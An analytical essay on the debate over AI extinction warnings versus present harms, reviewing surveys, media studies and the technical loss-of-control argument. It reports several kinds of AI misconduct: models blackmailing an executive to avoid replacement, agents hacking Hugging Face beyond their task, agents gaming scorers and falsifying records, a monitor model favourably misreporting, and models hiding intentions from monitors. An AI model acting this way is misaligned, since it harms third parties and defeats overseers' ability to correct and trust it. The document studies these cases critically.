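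Congress and the states also have other sources of ideas, however. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that a politician can listen to the warnings and still legislate mainly on present harms. But they end in 2024, before the warnings became louder and before the main state laws on frontier models, so they can't show what happened afterward.

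**Premise 2.** Even if all four effects occur, present harms may not lose attention, because total attention to AI can grow. Suppose a parliament holds 20 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. After a wave of warnings it holds 50, half of them about catastrophes. The share about present harms has fallen by half, but the number has risen from 20 to 25. If the parliament would have held 40 hearings on present harms without the warnings, though, the warnings have reduced the number by 15. Critics tend to look at the share and their opponents at the number, but the argument depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the warnings, which is the hardest to measure.

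Swoboda and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, and that ethics organisations still received funding. They accept that the two concerns may compete to some extent. For example, removing prejudice from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing to stop a system from resisting correction.

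### When one danger outweighs everything else

Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, give a reason to expect warnings to compete more with present harms for attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they criticise longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important, because preventing extinction always comes out ahead in longtermist calculations.

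The arithmetic multiplies the reduction in risk by the number of lives at stake. Suppose one project would certainly save 1,000 people, while another would reduce the chance of extinction by Δ*p*:

| Reduction in risk (Δ*p*) | Expected lives saved, counting 8 billion people alive today | Expected lives saved, counting 10<sup>15</sup> future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | 1 billion |
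| One in 100 million | 80 | 10 million |

In the second row, the project that saves 1,000 people is better if future people aren't counted, but much worse if they are. Müller and Spielkamp also object that the probabilities are personal opinions that look like measurements, and that such a sum shouldn't obscure violations of people's rights.

But in the first row, the project to prevent extinction comes out ahead even if future generations count for nothing. Someone like Evan Hubinger, who thinks extinction within a decade is a real possibility, doesn't need longtermism to make it his priority, and neither does Amodei when he worries about the next twelve months. Someone who thinks the chance is practically zero will see the same spending as a waste. The dispute over attention is therefore partly about whether the warnings are true. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas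 (2023) identify differing probability estimates as one root of the disagreement, and trace disputes over urgency and funding to them.

### Why present harms might be neglected anyway

Before 2023, the harms that critics list were already neglected for many reasons other than warnings about loss of control. Bristow and colleagues note that people who raised the alarm about biased algorithms struggled to get attention and funding, and that some suffered professionally for it, often at technology companies. In 2016, before Anthropic existed and six years before ChatGPT, researchers were already worried that misguided fears about AI would divert resources from its existing problems.

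Each harm also benefits someone. Governments and employers buy surveillance tools because they want to watch people. Companies save money by not paying for the text and pictures they use in training, and a rejected job applicant rarely learns that a program was biased. All of this could happen even if no one warned of extinction. The warnings might still make the neglect worse, but a critic has to show how much, and in most articles the charge rests on the two occurring at the same time.

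### The comparison with tobacco

The most developed recent version of the charge is Kayser-Bril's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026), also written for AlgorithmWatch. He starts in December 1953, when executives of several cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became their standard answer. Other industries copied them.

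Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by emphasising a possible future catastrophe, which makes documented harms look small and suggests that only the makers of the technology can control it. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act with discrimination and deepfakes in mind. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules of American companies. Afterwards, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doesn't think the executives needed a secret meeting like the one at the Plaza, since they could have noticed that the story worked.

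The comparison holds for the incentive, because a company that expects rules on its present products gains if officials delay, whether to wait for better evidence or to prepare for a different danger. It also holds for how some technology companies treat known harms. In March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products for addiction.

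The tobacco comparison is much weaker on the warnings themselves. Cigarette companies gained when people believed the doubts they spread, but an AI company that convinces people of its warning gives them a reason to restrict it. Kayser-Bril says that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He takes that as a sign that the AI companies' strategy is new, but it may equally mean that industries seldom expect to profit from frightening people about what they sell.

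The comparison also doesn't fit how the companies behaved. Kayser-Bril accuses executives of duplicity because those who signed the pause letter didn't pause. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed it. Meta, his example of tobacco-style doubt, spent those years dismissing talk of extinction. Its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, said that current problems deserved full attention. Meta was then giving away models that rules against catastrophe might have restricted, so the distraction argument can serve a company's interests too.

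The warnings also play a small part, at most, in the lobbying record. OpenAI did not base its case for softening the AI Act on catastrophe, and neither did the most common justifications that Birhane and her colleagues found. Von der Leyen's speech shows that the warning reached the top of the Commission, but the order of events doesn't show that it caused her to weaken the Act. The tobacco companies also contradicted outside scientists' findings, whereas some outside scientists, such as Bengio, give the same warning about loss of control as the AI companies.

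### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of such warnings on ordinary people in three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. The first surveyed 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

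The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

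The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines, in points on the rating scale. The adjusted *P* value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* |
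|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
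| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. They don't seem to have distracted people from immediate harms, since only one number in the lower rows is negative. In the second study, participants who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just misses the 5 per cent significance threshold after adjustment. The larger third study found a small increase instead, so the drop was probably due to chance. In the first study, the catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of immediate harm.

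In the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones in every group, and rated the impact of the two about equally. The article's title slightly overstates the results, since Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

Five headlines on a screen are also mild exposure compared with the attention Coxon's warning received in autumn 2026. And participants could rate both dangers highly without giving anything up, while a senator who spends the afternoon on runaway agents can't spend it on facial recognition, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once. The experiments are good evidence that warnings don't make people stop caring about present harms, but legislators, funders and editors could still care about those harms and neglect them.

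### Newspapers, research money and governments

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and found 16,312, from 27 countries, that reported negative effects. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

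| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy, bias and copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Privacy alone appeared in 13.6 per cent of the articles and discrimination in 13.0 per cent, each nearly twice as often as existential risk. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of extinction crowded everything else out of the news. The figures fit Lennard's complaint about data centres better, since environmental harm received about a quarter as much coverage as extinction.

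Paywalls and dead links kept the study's researchers from reading most of the articles they had found. When they checked a sample of the model's work, they found about 15 per cent of the effects in a plainly wrong category. The study ends two years before the warnings of autumn 2026, and it doesn't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose. Coxon's resignation would make a good test, because its timing had nothing to do with news about discrimination. A researcher could count the articles on each subject in the weeks before and after. Data centres had become an election issue by November. AI Now Institute's *Press Archives* lists a discussion titled "Americans vote down data centers, AI and oligarchy", held three days after the vote.

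Müller and Spielkamp offer some support for the critics on money and access. They report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This is decent evidence that people worried about extinction had influence. But the sum doesn't show how much research on bias lost, because a donor who cares about extinction might have given nothing to that research even if AI safety had not existed. Bristow and colleagues note that people on the safety side dispute that there is an imbalance.

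In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) look for traces of these ideas in government policy. They compare the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology, DAIR's research philosophy, and a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity. They argue that all three present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy, and so make governments seem to have fewer options than they do.

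Oldenburg and Papyshev then find similar assumptions in the policies of several governments. Biden's order, for example, set a regulatory threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which they say equates size with danger and pushes labour and economic harms aside. Swoboda and colleagues cite a different part of the same order as proof that leaders did not neglect such harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't explain how the ideas reach policymakers, so their study shows that the texts and policies are similar but doesn't show that the warnings changed anyone's priorities.

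Their account also suggests that opposition to regulation drew Washington's attention away from present harms more than fear of extinction did. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, along with its provisions on bias and fraud, and replaced it with one about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The new order is much closer to Andreessen's manifesto than to the warnings about extinction.

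### Whether warnings postpone regulation

A related charge is that companies talk about future systems because rules for those systems place no burden on them today. The charge fits some proposals well, such as Altman and Brockman's memo, which gives no figure for its capability thresholds, so nobody can say when the first duty would begin. It fits Amodei's plan less well, because the duties in that plan would start with the next frontier model a company trained.

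Legislators have not had to choose between the two kinds of harm. The AI Act became law in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev describe it as aimed mainly at present harms. Britain's AI Security Institute studies loss of control as well as misuse and bias. Some measures serve both purposes. Requiring a company to disclose how it trained a model can help both an artist who suspects theft and an evaluator looking for hidden objectives. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, considers the extinction claims unsubstantiated, but she points to established risk assessment methods, which engineers could apply to AI systems whatever they think about extinction.

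*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that had told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, recommends a "joined-up approach" for a similar reason: decisions about a technology now may limit people's choices later. A government that can't make a company explain a biased hiring program today will hardly be able to make it explain a much more capable system in five years. But joint rules can't address every harm. A legislature would still need copyright law to get illustrators paid and a separate measure, such as putting evaluators inside companies like Anthropic to look for signs of deception, to protect people from a swarm of agents.

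## The technical case for loss of control

The argument that people could lose control of AI rests on how developers train AI systems, what a capable system needs to reach almost any goal, and how much of its activity people can check. It doesn't depend on what Amodei or Altman says about his own company, and most of it is older than the companies. Evidence about whether real systems behave as the argument predicts is much newer, and a good part of it comes from the companies.

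### The argument step by step

Developers train large AI models rather than writing down what they should do in every situation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training therefore rewards what the scorer measures, which may differ from what the developer wants. Specialists call it reward hacking when a model scores well without doing what the developer wants. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race.

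A task that pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail shows when training encourages cheating. Let *p* be the chance of passing honestly, *q* the chance that a cheat would fool the scorer, *d* the chance that a monitor catches it, and *c* the penalty if the monitor does. Cheating earns more on average when

$$q(1-d) - cd > p.$$

If the task is impossible, *p* is zero and honesty earns nothing. With *q* at 50 per cent, cheating still earns an average reward of 0.05 if the monitor catches nine cheats in ten and only withholds the point. Adding a penalty of 1 makes the average reward for cheating negative, but it stays positive if the monitor catches only three in ten.

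Another drawback of penalties is that cheats the monitor misses still earn the reward. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) mentions research suggesting that models trained under such monitoring learned to leave their intentions out of their written reasoning. A developer can instead reward a model for reporting that a task is impossible, which strengthens its incentive to be honest. OpenAI says it is now doing more of this.

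Staying switched on and gaining resources help a capable agent achieve most goals, including harmless ones. This is called instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent has a random goal, which assigns every possible outcome a random value between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach only one outcome, it gets 0.5 on average. If it can choose the best of *k* outcomes, it averages *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 0.67 for two outcomes and 0.91 for ten. Switching the agent off leaves it with one outcome, while money, computers and passwords give it more to choose from. The calculation assumes random goals and an agent that chooses well, so it doesn't show how often a real language model will behave like this.

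Oversight gets harder as agents become faster and more numerous. If agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, people have 1,000 false alarms to examine each day. At ten minutes each, that takes about 167 hours. A less sensitive monitor would save time but miss more real problems.

Together these steps describe an agent that pursues something its developers didn't intend, benefits from access they didn't grant, and acts faster than they can check. The argument fails if developers learn to reward the right behaviour, or if their monitoring improves as quickly as the agents do. It also doesn't establish that AI would cause extinction, which would require further assumptions about what the agents could do and how people would respond.

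Summerfield and his colleagues work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), so they have no AI model to sell. They are among the sharpest critics of the experimental evidence, but they accept that loss of control is possible in theory. They also add their own reason for thinking so: the text used to train models is full of human schemes to deceive people and gain power, and a model could copy them.

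### From Turing to Russell

Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that if people can't interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. He also worried that a machine might work so fast that it did its damage before anyone understood what it was doing.

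I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of self-improvement in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book "Superintelligence". He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a very capable system needn't be kind. Altman recommended the book on his blog in early 2015.

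Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, points out that a robot told to fetch the coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He and three colleagues at Berkeley worked out a possible remedy in "The Off-Switch Game", which considers a robot that doesn't know what its owner wants. If an action has an even chance of being worth +10 or −6 to the owner, the average result is +2 when the robot acts at once. If the robot waits, and an owner who knows the true value can switch it off, the average is +5, because the owner prevents the bad outcome. A robot that is unsure of people's wishes therefore has a reason to accept correction. This depends on the owner judging well and the robot staying unsure, and developers don't build today's language models this way.

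The argument's age doesn't make it true. Turing, Wiener and Good had no capable systems to examine, and they could all have been wrong.

### Blackmail and covert action in the laboratory

Companies that sell AI models took part in two of the best-known studies, both from 2025. In "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including its own, as office assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 79 per cent.

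These percentages are a poor guide to how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, Anthropic concedes in its supplementary material that the story put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways to reach its goal. In another version, Anthropic asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of runs where it concluded that it was a test. This is evidence that the model was not merely playing along with an obvious fiction, though a model's stated conclusion may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

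Apollo Research and OpenAI studied scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. They measured covert actions, such as withholding information relevant to a task, in more than 180 test environments. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions in 13 per cent of cases. After training to reason about written rules against scheming, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for the smaller o4-mini. But statements that the model was being tested also became more common after training, and the researchers found evidence that awareness of being tested lowered the rate of covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside testing.

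Both studies mostly assume the company is in the right. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that two of the Apollo and OpenAI environments tested whether a model would secretly report illegal activity to the authorities, but didn't specify what the model should do. The paper's own experiments set a company's interests against the law, and its title describes agents covering up fraud and violent crime. An agent that destroys evidence for its employer is dangerous, but the employer hasn't lost control of it.

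### The lesson from Washoe and Nim

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers were thrilled, but they hadn't worked out how often such a combination would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, who mostly repeated signs for food and tickles until he got them.

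They also argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 became famous for a model that posed as a blind person to get a gig worker to solve a puzzle designed to block bots. People who retell the story rarely mention that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the web browsing for the model.

Many studies also lack a control group. In one widely discussed experiment, researchers told a model to finish a series of maths problems and also to let itself be shut down, and it sometimes overrode the shutdown. The critics propose a control in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. If the model was just as inconsistent in that test, the shutdown result would reflect contradictory instructions rather than a tendency to preserve itself.

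They also object to words like "pretending" and "willing", because a language model can play many characters, just as an actor can convincingly play a gangster without being violent. This is a fair objection to claims about what a model wants. It matters less to the victim of a blackmail email, which does the same harm even if the model is only playing a blackmailer.

The critics want tests with hypotheses and controls, and figures for how often a behaviour occurs. AISI's recent experiments supply some of these. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models the role of coding assistants inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to help with the research.

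A larger test in April used 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that no model began sabotage unprompted. The institute then handed the models unfinished work in which an earlier model had already started to sabotage the research:

| Model | Share of cases in which it continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
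| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When Mythos Preview continued, what it told the user differed from its written reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know why. Opus 4.7's clean result suggests that the tendency doesn't simply grow with each release.

Finding no unprompted sabotage is good news, but it doesn't rule out sabotage at a low rate. If a test of 297 independent cases finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (statisticians divide 3 by the number of cases to get a 95 per cent upper limit). Even a rate of one in a thousand would mean 30 saboteurs among 30,000 agents. The models could also tell AISI's scenarios from ordinary use when asked. After its previous round of tests, AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when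 confident of success, and that its method could miss such behaviour.

Two later results are less reassuring. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unrequested attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI says that in its own alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be true because the tests cover different behaviour, but they give a buyer quite different impressions of the model.

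### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise asks an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

On 8 July an agent that had concluded in its reasoning that its task was impossible left a request for help in a shared part of OpenAI's systems. Other agents found the request and began using the space as a message board. The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and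 about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

The agents had devised a way to produce the flag for any task within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days trying to make the cheat look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack gained the agents nothing and they could have submitted their flags days earlier.

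The agents were also quite well organised. One sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and others risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents using the board before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped for this reason but carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" and left.

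At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small experiments. They were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. METR found few attempts to deceive people, and the worst involved a misleading description of malicious code.

The attack meets the first condition for loss of control, since the agents acted against what OpenAI intended. Whether it meets the second, that people couldn't reliably correct or stop them, depends on the date. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, and then began stopping the test. Nobody has reported that the agents resisted being stopped. OpenAI didn't control these agents for eleven days, mostly because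 it didn't know what they were doing, but it could stop them once it knew.

The incident matches the theoretical argument unusually closely. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected passwords and access because these might be useful to the group, as would be expected from instrumental convergence. But the agents seem to have been pursuing a good score, and there is no sign that they had a lasting goal beyond the test.

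The investigation also showed how hard oversight has become. METR's team had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators found that it made errors and described other agents' conduct too favorably, and they couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

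METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI, which set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information. The team couldn't question the main model, and the scope didn't include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything. Given these limits, the published account is more likely to be incomplete than exaggerated, because OpenAI had little reason to make its own failure look worse.

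### Similar cases elsewhere

AISI had its own incident later that month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

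AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them appear to have no legitimate solution. But an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the misconfiguration can't fully explain the behavior.

It is less clear whether the agent treated its victims as real in its reasoning. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes an excerpt in which the agent considered it likely that the GitHub website was "genuinely real", but apparently took the developers to be part of the exercise. An agent that attacks people it has mistaken for characters in a test is still dangerous, though better information about where the test ends might fix the problem.

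That ambiguity is greater in four incidents at Anthropic, where Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the people running the tests had mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Anthropic later searched its records and found no other case as serious. These incidents are better evidence of careless testing than of Claude's readiness to disobey. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

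### Was it just negligence?

Most of the case for blaming the company instead of the technology comes from OpenAI's own account. In late May, a team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how much this mattered. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests. It hadn't applied the safeguards that protect its customers, or the monitoring it used on many other projects. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

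On this evidence, a more careful company would probably have prevented the attack. OpenAI's missing safeguards explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why they attacked. The cheating that OpenAI's training had reinforced helps to explain that, and the company needs to understand the cause before it builds more capable agents. OpenAI is responsible for the missing safeguards and, because it designed the training, for the reinforced cheating too.

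So negligence and misalignment are compatible explanations of the incident, and the disagreement is about the future. If carelessness is the main problem, liability, security rules and competent management should keep later models under control. If the argument about oversight is right, those same measures will become less effective as agents become more capable. The 100-fold reduction supports the first view, though OpenAI measured it itself. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade its monitoring when told to try, which is some evidence for the second.

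Amodei treats the attack as a warning to the whole industry, which benefits Anthropic or at least keeps it from looking complacent about its own incidents. AISI's experience is better evidence for his point because the institute exists to test models safely and was still surprised.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most thorough case against expecting a loss of control. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They argue that a highly capable system with no access to a bank account or a factory has little power, and that its owners can decide how much to grant.

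They also think developers rely too much on making the model itself safe. Engineers can also limit a system's permissions, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs. And they doubt that anyone would trust a badly misaligned system with much. A system that took instructions to absurd extremes would fail at small tasks, so businesses would reject it long before letting it run a factory.

The events of July support part of this argument. Ordinary precautions worked when people used them, as when a human reviewer refused the malicious code. But the Hugging Face agents had never been on the market. The main one was an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and it had gained access that nobody had granted. Customers can't reject a product they haven't seen, so their choices do little to control models inside the laboratory. Limits on permissions could work there, if companies enforce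 them.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that accidents are impossible. They favour making society resilient over restricting who may build AI, partly because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies. Their disagreement with Amodei is about whether people can keep adding controls faster than AI systems learn to get around them, and one year of incidents can't settle that question.

### What independent experts think

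The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the closest thing to a collective scientific assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it under Yoshua Bengio, with backing from over 30 countries and international organisations. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously, and that experts disagreed about how likely a serious loss of control was. The report appeared in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack.

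The largest survey of researchers is older still. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15 per cent responded, or 2,778 people. Different subgroups answered differently worded questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Mean answer |
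|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last question describes only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the probability should be no higher than for the first. But its median answer was higher, which suggests that many respondents were giving rough impressions. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large figures. Researchers worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply, though the invitation did not mention extinction. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

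People with a record of accurate forecasting gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 of these "superforecasters" and 80 experts debated the risks for months. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median estimate was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts ones, because the AI Impacts questions also covered disempowerment. But both groups in the tournament answered the same question, and the debate did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

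## How to tell sincere warnings from self-serving ones

Very few people can examine an AI company's most advanced models, so everyone else has to decide how far to trust those who can. A speaker's motive matters for that decision, but it doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. Readers can check for themselves Amodei's argument that a misaligned swarm would do more damage if its agents were more capable. But they are relying on his word when he writes that AI progress has become drastically faster since the summer, so it is relevant that his company was about to sell shares.

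An outside check can reduce that reliance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter by a disgruntled customer of Anthropic, describes what the evaluator METR found after working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It thought Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about four-fifths of the gain. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers still have to take that part on trust.

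### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages in "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982). Suppose the danger from AI lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only an executive knows where. He wants the public to react as if the danger were *b* higher than it is, and the public knows this. He can't credibly give an exact figure, because he would always be tempted to add a little. But the public may still believe him if he says only "low" or "high".

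In the version of their model where both sides care about the square of the error, the boundary between "low" and "high" is at ½ − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.1, the executive says "high" whenever the danger is above 0.3, and the public learns only that it is between 0.3 and 1. If *b* is 0.25 or more, the boundary falls to zero, so he says "high" whatever he knows and the public learns nothing.

Executives do tend to be vague. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to estimate the likelihood of the worst case. According to KSAT, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". A self-interested speaker would be vague in Crawford and Sobel's model, but an honest speaker with no good estimate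 would be vague too.

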